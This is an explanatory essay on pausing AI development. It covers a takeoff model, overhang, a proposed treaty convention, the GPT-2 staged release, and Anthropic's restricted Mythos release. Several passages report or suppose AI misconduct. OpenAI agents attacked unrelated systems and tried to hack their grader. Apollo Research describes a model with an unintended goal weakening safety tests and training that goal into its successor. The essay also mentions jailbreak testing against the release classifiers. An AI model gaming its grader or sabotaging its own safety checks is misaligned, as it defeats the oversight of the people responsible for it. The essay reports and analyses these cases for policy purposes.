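Gan takes most of his numbers from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development and proposes policy. In the group's example, AI goes from fully automating software engineering to outperforming top experts at nearly all mental work in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Without safety research, the final system would be about 57 times as dangerous as Gan's ceiling allows. To meet it, researchers would have to halve the danger almost six times (2^5.84 is about 57).

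If a company devoted all its compute to safety, each halving would take about 2.9 months, so the work would take at least 17.2 months. The deadline allows 30 months (the original 18 plus 12). The work takes longer if research is less productive than Gan assumes. If productivity is less than 0.57 (17.2/30) times what Gan assumes, the company can't keep both promises under any rule.

Even that is optimistic, because a company using all its compute for safety could not develop anything. Gan therefore looks for a workable schedule, in which the company does only safety research for a year and then carries out the development it would have done at full speed, a year late. Because the company's compute has kept growing, this development takes an eighth of it instead of half, and the company uses the rest for safety.

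Both promises hold under this schedule if productivity is at least 0.69 times the assumed level. At 0.69, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 8%. Between 0.57 and 0.69, Gan does not know whether any schedule would work.

Under this schedule, customers get no service for 30 months and lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years. If the regulator could be sure that research was at least as productive as Gan assumes, a different schedule would reduce that loss to 4.1%, although customers would still lose about half of the first two years' value. Evidence about how well safety research works would therefore make a pause easier to promise and reduce customers' losses.

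If safety research achieves nothing, slowing AI development can make catastrophe more likely. In one of Gan's examples, limiting the compute used to develop stronger models delays the final system by a year and raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because people spend more time exposed to each dangerous system before the final one.

The thresholds of 0.57 and 0.69 are illustrative, not real-world estimates. Gan sets the assumed productivity by working backwards from the AI Futures Project's judgment that strict regulation could cut the risk from 75% to about 40%. Whatever the figures, a regulator cannot guarantee both a strict limit on danger and a short delay without some minimum for how productive safety research is.

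Gan also compares start dates for a 12-month pause in which the company moves its development compute to safety. If safety research is equally productive throughout and its lessons keep their value, pausing at the start is best and cuts the risk from 75% to 15%. If research becomes three times as productive by the end and half of the early lessons become obsolete, the best time to start is after about nine months, but this cuts the risk only to 27%, compared with 30% for a pause at the start. Bostrom's preference for a late pause therefore depends on how much more productive safety research becomes as AI improves and how much of the earlier work still applies.

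### What the time is for

In all three analyses, time is valuable only for what people learn about the danger or do to reduce it, not for settling the transition decisions. If safety researchers made no progress for a year but legislators decided who commands automated police, the year would be wasted by this measure.

The same difference appears in a dispute about whether a pause was already worthwhile in 2023. That March, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Signatories included the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Its closing passage, reproduced in *FLI open letter pause giant AI experiments*, called for a long "AI summer" in which people would enjoy the systems they had and "give society a chance to adapt".

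Amodei thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023, because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. Models then could not act coherently on their own or deceive people to any great extent, so studying them to learn how to control powerful AI was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By September 2026, there was plenty to study. In one incident that year, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded them.

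Amodei has a good argument about technical research. It matches Bostrom's reason for pausing late and Belrose's low opinion of the safety theories researchers produced before they had capable models. In the terms of the invented example, a pause in 2023 would have been close to a year of learning nothing. But Gan points out that Amodei's view of today's research, though a reason for optimism, doesn't give regulators a number they can rely on.

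The time could also have been used to practise cooperating. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, supported the letter but expected a six-month pause to have very little effect on the pace of progress. In *On the FLI AI-Risk Open Letter*, he valued the pause almost entirely as a symbol and a precedent that could build good habits and lay the groundwork for later cooperation. Companies and governments can practise stopping together before any model is dangerous. If they first try it in an emergency, they will have to work out, while the danger is growing, who checks compliance and who may end the pause.

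Amodei also wants time for public deliberation, and that reason also applied in 2023. Six months would have been too short to settle who should control powerful AI, but legislators could have started. They did not need a pause to do so, however, and three years later most of the questions are still open.

How long a wait needs to be depends on what the time is for. Two weeks may be enough to run more tests on a new model, but it is far too short for people who think the danger is extreme. Häggström compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where the only safe choice is to stop. He writes in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) that Anthropic's 14-day wait is like slowing to 85 km/h.

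In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project doubts that researchers are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to make superintelligence safe. He thinks they need many years. The United States is nowhere near that far ahead of China, so he thinks a long slowdown probably requires an international agreement. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try to negotiate.

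If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, Lifland would resume development as slowly as possible without losing. The first months of such a pause could be worthwhile even if safety researchers discovered nothing, because Americans would learn whether China was willing to stop.

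## Does a pause leave more time for the decisions that follow it?

Whatever people learn during a pause, AI development may go faster afterwards. A pause on training new models does not stop chip production or data centre construction, and researchers may keep finding better methods. Developers can use this unused capacity, called the overhang, as soon as the pause ends. The most powerful AI then arrives later than it would have without the pause, but the last part of its development takes less time.

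AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* suggests measuring overhang by how much more compute developers could put into training if the rules let them. If a government banned larger training runs for a year and changed nothing else, a company's compute might quadruple in that time. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimated in 2025 that better methods were also cutting the compute needed to train a model to a given level about threefold a year. At those rates, the first training run after the ban could have twelve times the effective compute of the last one before it.

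If the last stage of AI development goes faster after a pause, that could defeat the pause's purpose, because many decisions about the transition will come up during that stage. Belrose's *AI pause will likely backfire* warns that a fast takeoff gives people very poor feedback on what they try. If a new generation of AI appears every few weeks, lawmakers cannot see how one rule worked before they need the next.

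### A model of the takeoff

Gan's model of risk ceilings and deadlines can also be used to estimate how much time a pause adds and removes. It covers the takeoff, his name for the stretch from automated software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts. Capability, *F*, rises from 0 to 1 over the takeoff, at the pace

dF/dt = φ(F) × √(xK)

*K* is the company's compute and *x* is the share it uses to develop stronger models. φ(F) is the productivity of research when the best model has capability *F*. It rises with *F* because AI models help build their successors. In Gan's example, it is ten times as high at the end as at the start.

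Research capacity is the square root of research compute, √(xK), so quadrupling that compute only doubles the pace of research. Compute doubles every six months, so capacity doubles every twelve. Without a pause, the takeoff lasts 18 months. In that time capacity grows 2.8-fold and productivity grows tenfold, so research ends up about 28 times as fast as it began. AI therefore takes about 15 months to get halfway and only about three more to finish.

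### What a year's pause does to the dates

In this model, getting from one level of capability to another takes a fixed amount of research, no matter when the company does it. The research completed by month *t* is proportional to 2^(t/12) − 1, so the whole takeoff requires 2^(18/12) − 1, or about 1.83, units of research.

If the company stops developing stronger models for the first 12 months, its research capacity has doubled by the time it resumes. It then finishes in month *T*, where

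2^(T/12) − 2 = 1.83

This gives *T* = 23.2. The takeoff lasts 11.2 months instead of 18, and a year's pause delays its end by only 5.2 months.

For a pause of *d* months that starts in month *z*, the equation becomes

2^(T/12) = 2^(18/12) + 2^(z/12) × (2^(d/12) − 1)

The table gives the results for several pauses, leaving the pause itself out of the length of each half.

| Pause | First half of the takeoff | Second half | Delay to the end |
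|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.1 months | 2.9 months | None |
| 12 months, at the start | 9.1 months | 2.1 months | 5.2 months |
| 36 months, at the start | 2.8 months | 0.8 months | 21.6 months |
| 12 months, at the halfway point | 15.1 months | 1.5 months | 10.6 months |
| 12 months, with compute frozen too | 15.1 months | 2.9 months | 12 months |

With a three-year pause at the start, the takeoff ends in month 39.6. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) gives the same date for a country that pauses for 36 months and then restarts. The pause would leave plenty of time for preparation, but the whole takeoff would then last less than four months.

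A one-year pause at the halfway point postpones the end of development by almost a year, because little development remains to speed up. It also gives people a year to study AI much more capable than the models at the start. But the remaining half then takes about six weeks instead of three months.

If the company's compute does not grow during the pause, the company resumes where it stopped. It finishes a full year later than it would have without the pause, and no stage is shorter.

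### Danger while waiting and danger while advancing

The speed-up also changes the risk of catastrophe, though not always for the worse. Gan's formula for the danger at any moment is

λ = [h(F) + k(F) × dF/dt] × e^(−S)

The first term, h(F), is the state hazard, the monthly danger of having a model of capability *F* in use. The second is the step hazard, the danger of training a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet. The step hazard depends on how far capability advances. *S* is the stock of safety knowledge, which reduces both hazards.

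A pause stops the step hazard, because dF/dt is zero. The state hazard continues, because the company still runs its existing model. After the pause, the company still needs the same increase in F, so the total step hazard is unchanged unless safety research has reduced it. But the company moves through the later levels faster, so it is exposed to each level's state hazard for less time.

For this reason, a pause can reduce the danger even if safety researchers make no progress. In Gan's example, a 12-month pause at the start would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 70%. A pause that began after about month 12.8 would raise the chance, because the company would spend the year running a more dangerous model.

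In this calculation, spending less time with a powerful model helps safety but hurts deliberation. Each month with the model prolongs exposure to its dangers, but it also gives a legislature time to find out what the model does. A company that rushes through the last levels reduces both the exposure and the time to learn.

Gan's result also assumes that the step hazard is proportional to speed. If developing twice as fast were more than twice as dangerous per month, catching up after a pause could increase the overall risk. Gan notes that this is the usual worry about overhang.

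### Would development really catch up?

History offers little support for the idea that a technology catches up after a pause. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023) examined several hundred graphs of technological progress, looking for cases where something outside the field interrupted a steady trend and unusually fast growth followed because some important input had kept improving.

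The closest match was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939, when industry turned to war production, and did not properly resume until 1963. Engineers had developed jet engines for aircraft in the meantime, and after a jet-powered car broke the record, speeds rose very quickly for two years but still did not quite return to the old trend.

The article suggests several reasons why catching up is rare. Governments often extend temporary bans or replace them with permanent rules. Investors move their money elsewhere, and students choose other careers. Demand for the input may also fall, which matters for AI because AI is one of the main markets for advanced chips.

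These reasons are weaker for a short pause late in AI development. If AI already does most of the research, a company does not have to win back many researchers after the pause. A commenter on AI Impacts objected that most technologies are held back by research on the technology itself, while AI may be held back by compute, which will get cheaper with or without a pause.

It is harder to judge whether companies would keep buying chips during a pause. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) reports that at least 73% of one leading developer's compute spending in 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers. A ban on research and training would remove much of that demand. But Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool" and says that its customers and staff have historically wanted more than it had. It could use the chips for customers during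 a pause and return them to research afterward.

If compute doubled every 12 months instead of every six during a year's pause at the start of the takeoff, the takeoff would last 14.4 months after the pause and end 8.4 months later than it would without one. The pause would still speed up the takeoff substantially, but by less than with six-month doubling.

The square-root relationship is also an assumption. If the takeoff would last 18 months without a pause, the same pause would shorten it to 8.8 months if the pace of research were proportional to compute, or to 13.6 months if the pace grew with the fourth root of compute. A slower takeoff would leave more time with or without a pause. If it normally took 36 months, a year's pause at the start would delay the end by only two months, but 26 months of development would remain after the pause.

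The model may also understate the overhang, because it assumes that all work on stronger models stops. If a rule banned only the largest training runs, researchers could spend the year improving their methods on smaller models.

A regulator could still avoid a rush by lifting the limits gradually, so that the company follows its original 18-month path a year late, as in Gan's workable schedule. That would preserve the time for decisions, but the restrictions would have to last for 18 months after the pause officially ended.

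### Decisions that can be made early

Without such limits, a pause gives people more time before the transition and less in the middle of it. This helps with decisions they can make before seeing the most capable AI, such as who commands automated police.

A pause helps less with problems that nobody has foreseen. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* points out that someone in 1925 who tried hard to predict the next century would still have missed many of its major challenges. If the second half of the takeoff produces an unexpected weapon, a government that paused at the start has 2.1 months, rather than 2.9, to respond before the takeoff ends.

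Some early decisions can make the later period easier to manage. Even before it knows what the danger will be, a legislature could decide who has the authority to stop a dangerous use of AI and how long an emergency order may last. Officials could also prepare to use AI advice, because procurement and secrecy rules can keep them from using the best models when they need them.

### A convention at an agreed threshold

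MacAskill has proposed a much shorter pause, starting when the intelligence explosion is about to begin. The United States would promise to stop frontier AI development for a month once AI crossed a certain threshold. During that month it would hold a convention to draft treaties on the transition decisions, including any limits on further AI development.

A panel of experts would decide when AI had crossed the threshold, guided by technical tests, investment and economic data. One possible threshold, suggested in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, is the point when AI has automated half the work of machine learning researchers. Without a clear threshold, people might never agree that the emergency has started, because each advance may look modest on its own.

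Other countries could send delegates if they verifiably paused too and did not try to steal model weights. The United States would probably still have the final say. MacAskill compares this to the founding of the United Nations, when Americans wrote almost all of the charter.

A one-month pause is too short to create much overhang. In Gan's model, a pause of that length at the halfway point would shorten the second half by less than five days. The same pause at the start of the takeoff would move the end by about 11 days.

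A month is also very short for negotiating treaties, though delegates could extend the convention. MacAskill expects that they would arrive with much of the work done, as often happens before a country adopts a new constitution, and that AI would help them deliberate. They would then spend the month choosing between existing drafts, so the plan depends heavily on what governments do before the threshold.

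One objection is that the country in the lead has little reason to stop. MacAskill replies that a pause would make rivals less likely to steal that country's models, cut off its supplies or attack it before it became too powerful. He also thinks political leaders may be uneasy about an upheaval that could threaten their positions. These are plausible reasons, but a government that expected to win quickly might still prefer to keep going.

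If the United States soon became far more powerful than everyone else, it could also ignore any treaties it had signed. MacAskill suggests that it might choose to comply anyway, or that the treaties could require countries to develop later AI together. The second is better because it would change who controls the technology, but it would be much harder to get the leading country to accept.

The League of Nations and the United Nations give little reason to expect a grand convention to succeed. MacAskill finds narrower agreements, such as those on nuclear proliferation, chemical weapons and the ozone layer, more encouraging. But the convention he proposes would cover many subjects at once. He defends this breadth because the subjects interact and would become urgent at about the same time, and because unforeseen problems would need a forum.

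Timing is another weakness. Delegates would arrive too late if AI went from the threshold to superintelligence in days, and ordinary politics could cope if it took decades. MacAskill thinks several months to a few years is most likely. Even then, the panel could declare too early that AI had reached the threshold. The pause would also be risky for a leader only a month or two ahead.

MacAskill considers regulating each issue immediately the most compelling alternative to a convention. It would not depend on a panel or a last-minute meeting. He prefers the convention because people would know more by then and have better AI to help them, but governments could do both, and any rules they agreed on beforehand would leave the convention with less to settle.

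### Postponing a single decision

Governments can also delay an irreversible act without slowing AI. Settling other star systems is the clearest example. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, launching ten billion one-kilogram probes at 99% of the speed of light would take less energy than the Sun gives off in a minute. The first settlers might be able to defend a star system against anyone who came later, so the first launches could determine indefinitely who owns it.

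Humanity would lose very little by agreeing not to send such probes without broad international consent, even if the agreement delayed them by ten years, because most of the galaxies within reach are up to 30 billion years' travel away.

A treaty restricting the use of resources within the Solar System could be agreed now but take effect only when needed, for example once an intelligence explosion had started or once the space economy reached 1% of the size of Earth's. Governments may find it easier to agree to the treaty now, before it requires them to give anything up. The treaty would still need a way to stop a country that had become powerful enough to break it.

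This approach also works for some decisions on Earth. A country that has not decided who should command armed robots can refuse to buy any. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that governments consider banning certain kinds of digital minds, such as simulations of living people made without their consent. Until someone creates such a mind, nobody has to decide whether it may vote or own property.

A narrow delay gives up fewer of AI's benefits than a general pause, and it can last longer. But it works only when there is a specific act that people can identify and prevent. Governments can forbid a launch or a purchase more easily than a gradual shift of influence to AI advisers, because no single step in that shift may look like a decision.

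### Slowing the fastest part

A steady limit on research can leave more time for late decisions than a pause. In Gan's example, a limit that lets a company use only 7.7% of its compute to develop stronger models, instead of half, delays the final system by a year. The second half of the takeoff then takes 3.8 months, compared with 2.9 at full speed and 2.1 after a year's pause at the start. The drawback is longer exposure to each dangerous model.

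Another rule would make companies use older models for AI research. The AI Futures Project gives the example of a nine-month lag. Such a rule slows research most when AI has recently improved fastest, because the old model is then furthest behind the newest one. It therefore adds time late in the takeoff, when governments may need it most but the state hazard is also highest. In Gan's example, a 21-month lag raises the chance of catastrophe by 16.8 percentage points if safety research produces nothing.

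MacAskill and Moorhouse also consider starting the intelligence explosion earlier. If researchers find better algorithms now, AI will have fewer improvements left to make when it takes over the research. It will then reach the limits of available compute sooner, so the fastest period of progress may be less extreme. People would also have longer to use good AI advice before facing the hardest decisions.

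In Gan's equations, starting the takeoff earlier can make it slower. Suppose better algorithms allowed it to begin a year earlier, when the company had half as much research capacity, and nothing else changed. The takeoff would last 26.6 months instead of 18, and its second half would last 3.6 months instead of 2.9. But it would still end about three months earlier.

*An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* reaches a similar conclusion. Its model divides overhang into unused investment, hardware and software, and reducing one kind increases the others. If researchers stop improving software while chips keep getting better, AI will later be able to make many improvements quickly.

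But an early start gives up time before the transition, when safety researchers and legislators could be preparing, in exchange for a chance of slower progress at the peak. If AI finds far more improvements than people expected, the dangerous period will come sooner and still be fast. An early start is also harder to undo than a premature pause, because a government can lift a pause, but researchers will still know the algorithms they found.

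## What have staged and restricted releases postponed?

The pauses in Gan's model are hypothetical, but companies have withheld finished models since 2019. OpenAI released the text generator GPT-2 in four stages over nine months. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, which is unusually good at finding security flaws, to selected organisations. About nine weeks later, it released a model of the same class to the public. Both companies wanted to give others time to prepare, but they had to decide immediately who would get the model first.

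### GPT-2

On 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model it had trained to predict the next word in text from eight million web pages. The largest version had 1.5 billion parameters, or weights. It could continue a prompt for several fairly coherent paragraphs, though it often needed a few tries and sometimes described impossible things, such as fires burning under water.

OpenAI explained in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that it would publish only a much smaller version of GPT-2, because people might use the full model to produce deceptive, biased or abusive text in bulk. Its examples included fake news stories, impersonation and automated spam. It also withheld the training code and data. OpenAI knew that other researchers could reproduce the model, and hoped only to limit how many organisations did so at first and to give the field more time to discuss the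 consequences. It called the decision an experiment and was not sure that it was right.

In May, OpenAI turned the experiment into a staged release:

| Month in 2019 | Largest version OpenAI had published | What other groups had done by then |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | Some could have copied the full model, in OpenAI's view |
| May | 355 million | Hugging Face, an AI company, and the developers of Grover, a similar model, had withheld their largest versions |
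| August | 774 million | More than five groups had reproduced GPT-2, and Nvidia had trained a model with 8.3 billion parameters |
| November | 1.5 billion | Other developers had released larger models |

Between stages, researchers at four outside institutions studied versions that the public did not have. Cornell University tested how readily people believe machine-written news, and the Middlebury Institute of International Studies looked at how extremists might use the model. The University of Oregon worked on measuring bias, and the University of Texas at Austin on detecting the model's output.

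Cornell researchers found that 72% of one group of readers considered GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles, although a person had chosen which of GPT-2's articles to show. When the researchers asked people to rate credibility out of 10, the 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the largest 6.91. The Middlebury researchers showed that extremists could retrain GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism.

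OpenAI also built a detector, which caught about 95% of the largest version's texts. Even with that detection rate, if one text in 100 were machine-made and the detector wrongly flagged 5% of human writing, about five out of every six texts it flagged would be human-written. OpenAI thought a detector would probably need to be at least 99.9% accurate.

When OpenAI published the largest version in November, it said the small rise from 6.72 to 6.91 had made it more inclined to do so. It had also seen no strong evidence of misuse. So the wait had produced information relevant to the decision. But a worrying result could hardly have kept such a model from the public, because by then that was no longer under OpenAI's control.

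For several months, other groups had cooperated. In August, OpenAI reported that it had spoken with more than five groups that had reproduced GPT-2, and that nobody had yet published a full-size model. Connor Leahy, an independent researcher, announced that he had made a copy and would release it in defiance of OpenAI. He changed his mind after talking to OpenAI and other researchers, according to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University.

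This restraint ended later in August, when two master's students at Brown University who disagreed with it published the weights of their own 1.5-billion-parameter copy. In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues reported that the two had never worked on language models before and that the training used about $50,000 worth of cloud computing, which Google supplied through a research programme. They adapted the code of Grover, whose developers had withheld their own largest model. They argued that many others could do the same, and that large models were the best tool for countering text written by such models.

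People willing to use the students' copy waited about six months instead of nine. OpenAI still completed its schedule because it wanted to give other developers an example of a full staged release.

The delay also led OpenAI to make some decisions early. It chose who could study the unpublished model and wrote a standard legal agreement for sharing models between organisations. Many machine learning researchers objected because, as CSET recounts, they suspected a publicity stunt and thought OpenAI was damaging the field's tradition of openness and making its work harder to check. People in AI policy mostly welcomed an attempt to develop norms for risky research, even though GPT-2 was not especially dangerous.

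Irene Solaiman and colleagues at OpenAI described the process in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019). The company concluded that staged release, combined with sharing models with partners, would probably become a foundation of responsible publication. The field did not agree on firm norms that year, but several developers copied the approach. Under it, developers chose their own partners.

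*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed letting a neutral board decide who gets access to audit a model. Auditors picked by the developer may fear that they will lose their access if they write an unflattering report.

Because OpenAI withheld the training data, the Brown students had to assemble a substitute, which they also published, a result OpenAI cannot have wanted. Four years later, people were still downloading the substitute nearly 500,000 times a month, according to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023).

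### Claude Mythos Preview

Dario Amodei co-wrote the GPT-2 announcement. Seven years later, his company, Anthropic, withheld a model called Mythos Preview, and it had much better evidence that the model was dangerous than there had been for GPT-2. In one test, Mythos Preview turned known flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks 181 times. The company's previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, had done so twice in several hundred attempts. Anthropic also reported that Mythos Preview had found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times.

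Anthropic offered the model only through Project Glasswing, a restricted-access programme that it launched on 7 April 2026. The programme was meant to give the people who defend important software "a head start", according to Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing*. The company committed up to $100 million in free use and donated $4 million to open-source security organisations. Meanwhile, it planned to develop safeguards against misuse and try them first on a less dangerous model.

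Security professionals had some reason to believe the warning. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing*, Willison (2026) collected statements from maintainers of Linux and of curl, a common tool for transferring data. They had recently seen AI-written reports of flaws go from obvious junk to descriptions of real problems, and one maintainer was spending hours a day on them. Willison, an independent software developer who was not among the chosen partners, remarked that calling a model too dangerous to release is a great way to create buzz. But he accepted the restriction as a reasonable way to give trusted teams extra time.

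### What defenders repaired

By 22 May, the roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. Everyone who updated the browser was safer, including people who had no access to the model. This is a good reason to give the makers of widely used software access first.

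Progress was much slower in open-source software, which often depends on volunteers. Anthropic used its models to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. The figures for May come from its own report and from a dashboard quoted in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026). Later figures come from *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026).

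| Flaws in open-source software | 22 May | About five months after the launch |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected by Anthropic's models | 23,019 | 26,153 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 2,545 |
| Fixed | 97 | 421 or 202 |

Anthropic's dashboard showed more fixes than its more detailed ledger did. Patrick Garrity, who works for a company that sells data on software flaws, could not reconcile the two numbers.

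Even on the higher count, maintainers had fixed fewer than 2% of the suspected flaws, though some of the rest were minor or not real. By May, reviewers had examined 1,752 of the flaws that Mythos Preview rated as serious, and confirmed that 90.6% were real and 62.4% were serious. Garrity later found a larger discrepancy in the ledger, among flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of these high or critical, while the maintainers gave only 51.3% those ratings.

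The main obstacle was human labour. Someone had to reproduce each flaw, report it and write a repair, which took two weeks on average for a serious one. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down its reports. Meanwhile, customers of a new Anthropic security tool used Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model already on general sale, to fix more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. They could work faster largely because they were repairing their own code. Extra maintainers might therefore have helped open-source projects more than a better model or a longer restriction.

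Nine weeks is also short by the industry's standards. Researchers who find a flaw customarily wait 90 days before publishing it, so that the maintainers can repair it and users can install the update. Flaws reported on the day of the launch were still within that period when Anthropic released its public model. Installing updates promptly matters more than it used to, because attackers can work from a published flaw. Mythos took only 31 minutes to write an attack for a known flaw in the core of Windows, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

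In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) complained that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic wanted people to trust it without seeing the details. Anthropic had a sound reason for secrecy, since details of an unpatched flaw help attackers, but the secrecy left outsiders unable to check most of what the partners had found. Schneier also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. One of his readers replied that nobody could know this without the data Anthropic was withholding.

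### How quickly rivals caught up

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, independently tested the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. It had built a simulated company network that an attacker can take over in 32 steps, and it estimated that the attack would take a human expert 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It finished 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. The simulated network had no defenders or alarms, so the result applies best to small, poorly protected systems.

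OpenAI caught up within weeks. On 30 April, 23 days after Anthropic's announcement, Willison (2026) noted that AISI had found OpenAI's GPT-5.5 comparable to Mythos, and that GPT-5.5 was already generally available. GPT-5.5 completed the same simulated attack in three of ten attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. By then AISI had tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which succeeded in six of ten attempts and completed a second simulation that no earlier model had completed.

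Ten attempts are too few to rank models this close. A model with a 45% success rate would have about a 27% chance of succeeding three or fewer times in ten, and about a 26% chance of succeeding six or more times. GPT-5.5 may therefore have been as capable as the newer Mythos or some way behind it. Either way, OpenAI had a comparable model almost at once, and had been building it without help from Anthropic's release.

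Axios reported that OpenAI, like Anthropic, gave only vetted researchers and partners unrestricted access to its cyber-capable models, so not every attacker could necessarily use these skills by May. The head start lasts until attackers can get a similar model without such controls.

On 2 June 2026, Anthropic forecast in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that many other companies would have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, and warned that those companies might release them without safeguards against misuse. That would be between December 2026 and June 2027, roughly 8 to 14 months after Glasswing launched. If the forecast is right, open-source maintainers had used between a third and two-thirds of their head start by the time of Garrity's count.

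Such leads are short because the whole field is advancing quickly. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks the best models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both exceeded that trend.

### What the public got in June

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It used the same underlying model as the new Mythos 5, but separate AI systems called classifiers checked each request. If a request concerned cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or looked like an attempt to copy the model's abilities into a rival, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

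The public therefore waited nine weeks for help with programming, research and office work at about the level of Mythos Preview, and did not get the hacking skill that had caused the delay. The classifiers also inconvenienced ordinary users by catching harmless requests, including legitimate work by security staff and biologists.

The restriction on hacking depends on the classifiers. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, meaning a method that defeats the safeguards whatever the request, and found none. AISI made progress towards one in a brief initial test. Anthropic thought it was probably impossible to rule out such methods completely and aimed to make them slow and costly enough to detect.

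On 2 June, Anthropic wrote that it had not yet built the safeguards needed for a general release and that, to its knowledge, no other developer had either. A week later it released Fable 5 and described the safeguards as robust enough. The final tests may have finished during that week, but outsiders could not tell, and no law or independent body had set the standard that the safeguards had to meet.

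### Who counted as a defender

Some choices could not be postponed even for nine weeks. To give defenders a head start, Anthropic first had to decide who they were. The 12 organisations it named in April, counting itself, all have headquarters in the United States, and most are large technology companies. It did not name the other 40 or so. It later acknowledged that the first group had not represented power, water and healthcare well.

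On 2 June it added about 150 organisations, including some from those industries, in more than 15 countries. For most of them, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Prioritising such organisations is a sensible way to protect as many people as possible with limited access, but it favours global suppliers over national services. Canada's power companies, for example, serve a country of only about 40 million. A hospital without access might benefit from repairs to its suppliers' software, but it couldn't use the model on programs it had written itself.

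Anthropic had admitted about 200 organisations to Glasswing, or was about to admit them once they met its security requirements. It did not consider this enough. It expected that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would eventually need the most advanced cyber tools.

The US government's role in these choices was also settled quickly and informally. Anthropic discussed the model's offensive and defensive uses with officials before the launch. On 17 April, Amodei met White House officials while the administration was seeking wider access for itself, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, Trump Officials Meet to Discuss Mythos Access* (2026). The two sides had recently been in open conflict because Anthropic had refused to let the military use its software unconditionally. The administration had labelled the company a supply-chain risk, but by late April it was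 drafting guidance that would let agencies use Mythos anyway, as Axios reported.

That same week, the White House objected to admitting about 70 more companies, reportedly in part because of a lack of compute. Anthropic replied that "compute is not a constraint", according to Axios, and that it was discussing additional partners with the government. About a month later, Anthropic admitted twice as many organisations as it had first proposed, and credited several weeks of close collaboration with the government and others. The expansion went ahead, but the objection seems to have delayed it and perhaps changed who was on the list.

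Officials were thus helping to decide who else could have a tool they wanted for themselves. A government has good reason to keep such a tool from hostile states, but a foreign hospital or a small American software company had no formal way to argue that it should get access first. When Anthropic launched Mythos 5, it promised to widen access in consultation with the US government. Later that month, the government used an export-control order to temporarily suspend both new models.

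Anthropic's supporters can reply that somebody had to choose. Giving everyone the unrestricted model in April would have helped attackers as soon as it helped defenders, and giving it to nobody would have left the flaws in place until a less careful developer produced something similar. Giving it to a short list chosen by the company was probably better than either. That argument is most convincing in an emergency, when there is no time to set up a fairer process, and it weakens as the months pass.

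In April, Anthropic suggested that an independent body with members from companies and governments might eventually be best placed to do this work. The idea resembles the neutral board proposed after GPT-2. But on 6 October the company launched a larger programme of its own, in which security professionals apply for one of three levels of access to its most capable models, and moved the Glasswing members into one of those levels. OpenAI had a similar system. The companies could still change these rules or let someone else set them, but Anthropic was still deciding who qualified as a defender six months after the emergency programme began.

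## What goes on while a model is kept unreleased?

A company can still use a model that it keeps from the public. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported on 30 November that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models. Customers could not use the new models, but Anthropic's staff could test them immediately and, after two weeks, use them to develop later models.

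### Building the next model

In *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), the safety organisation Apollo Research argues that AI governance should begin with internal use. It reasons that developers are the first to use their most capable systems, and that AI research is the work they most want to speed up. If a model helps researchers finish its successor sooner, they then have a better assistant for building the model after that. This cycle doesn't require customers, so a company could repeat it several times while the public still had an old model.

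Apollo warns that a model might have acquired a goal its developers did not intend. If that model was doing AI research, it could weaken safety tests or train the same goal into its successor, and staff might not notice because they also relied on AI for much of the checking. Even if the model obeyed its developers perfectly, the company could gain great economic and political power before outsiders knew what it had built. Apollo therefore wants companies to decide in advance who may use a powerful model internally and for what, and to share some of this information with governments.

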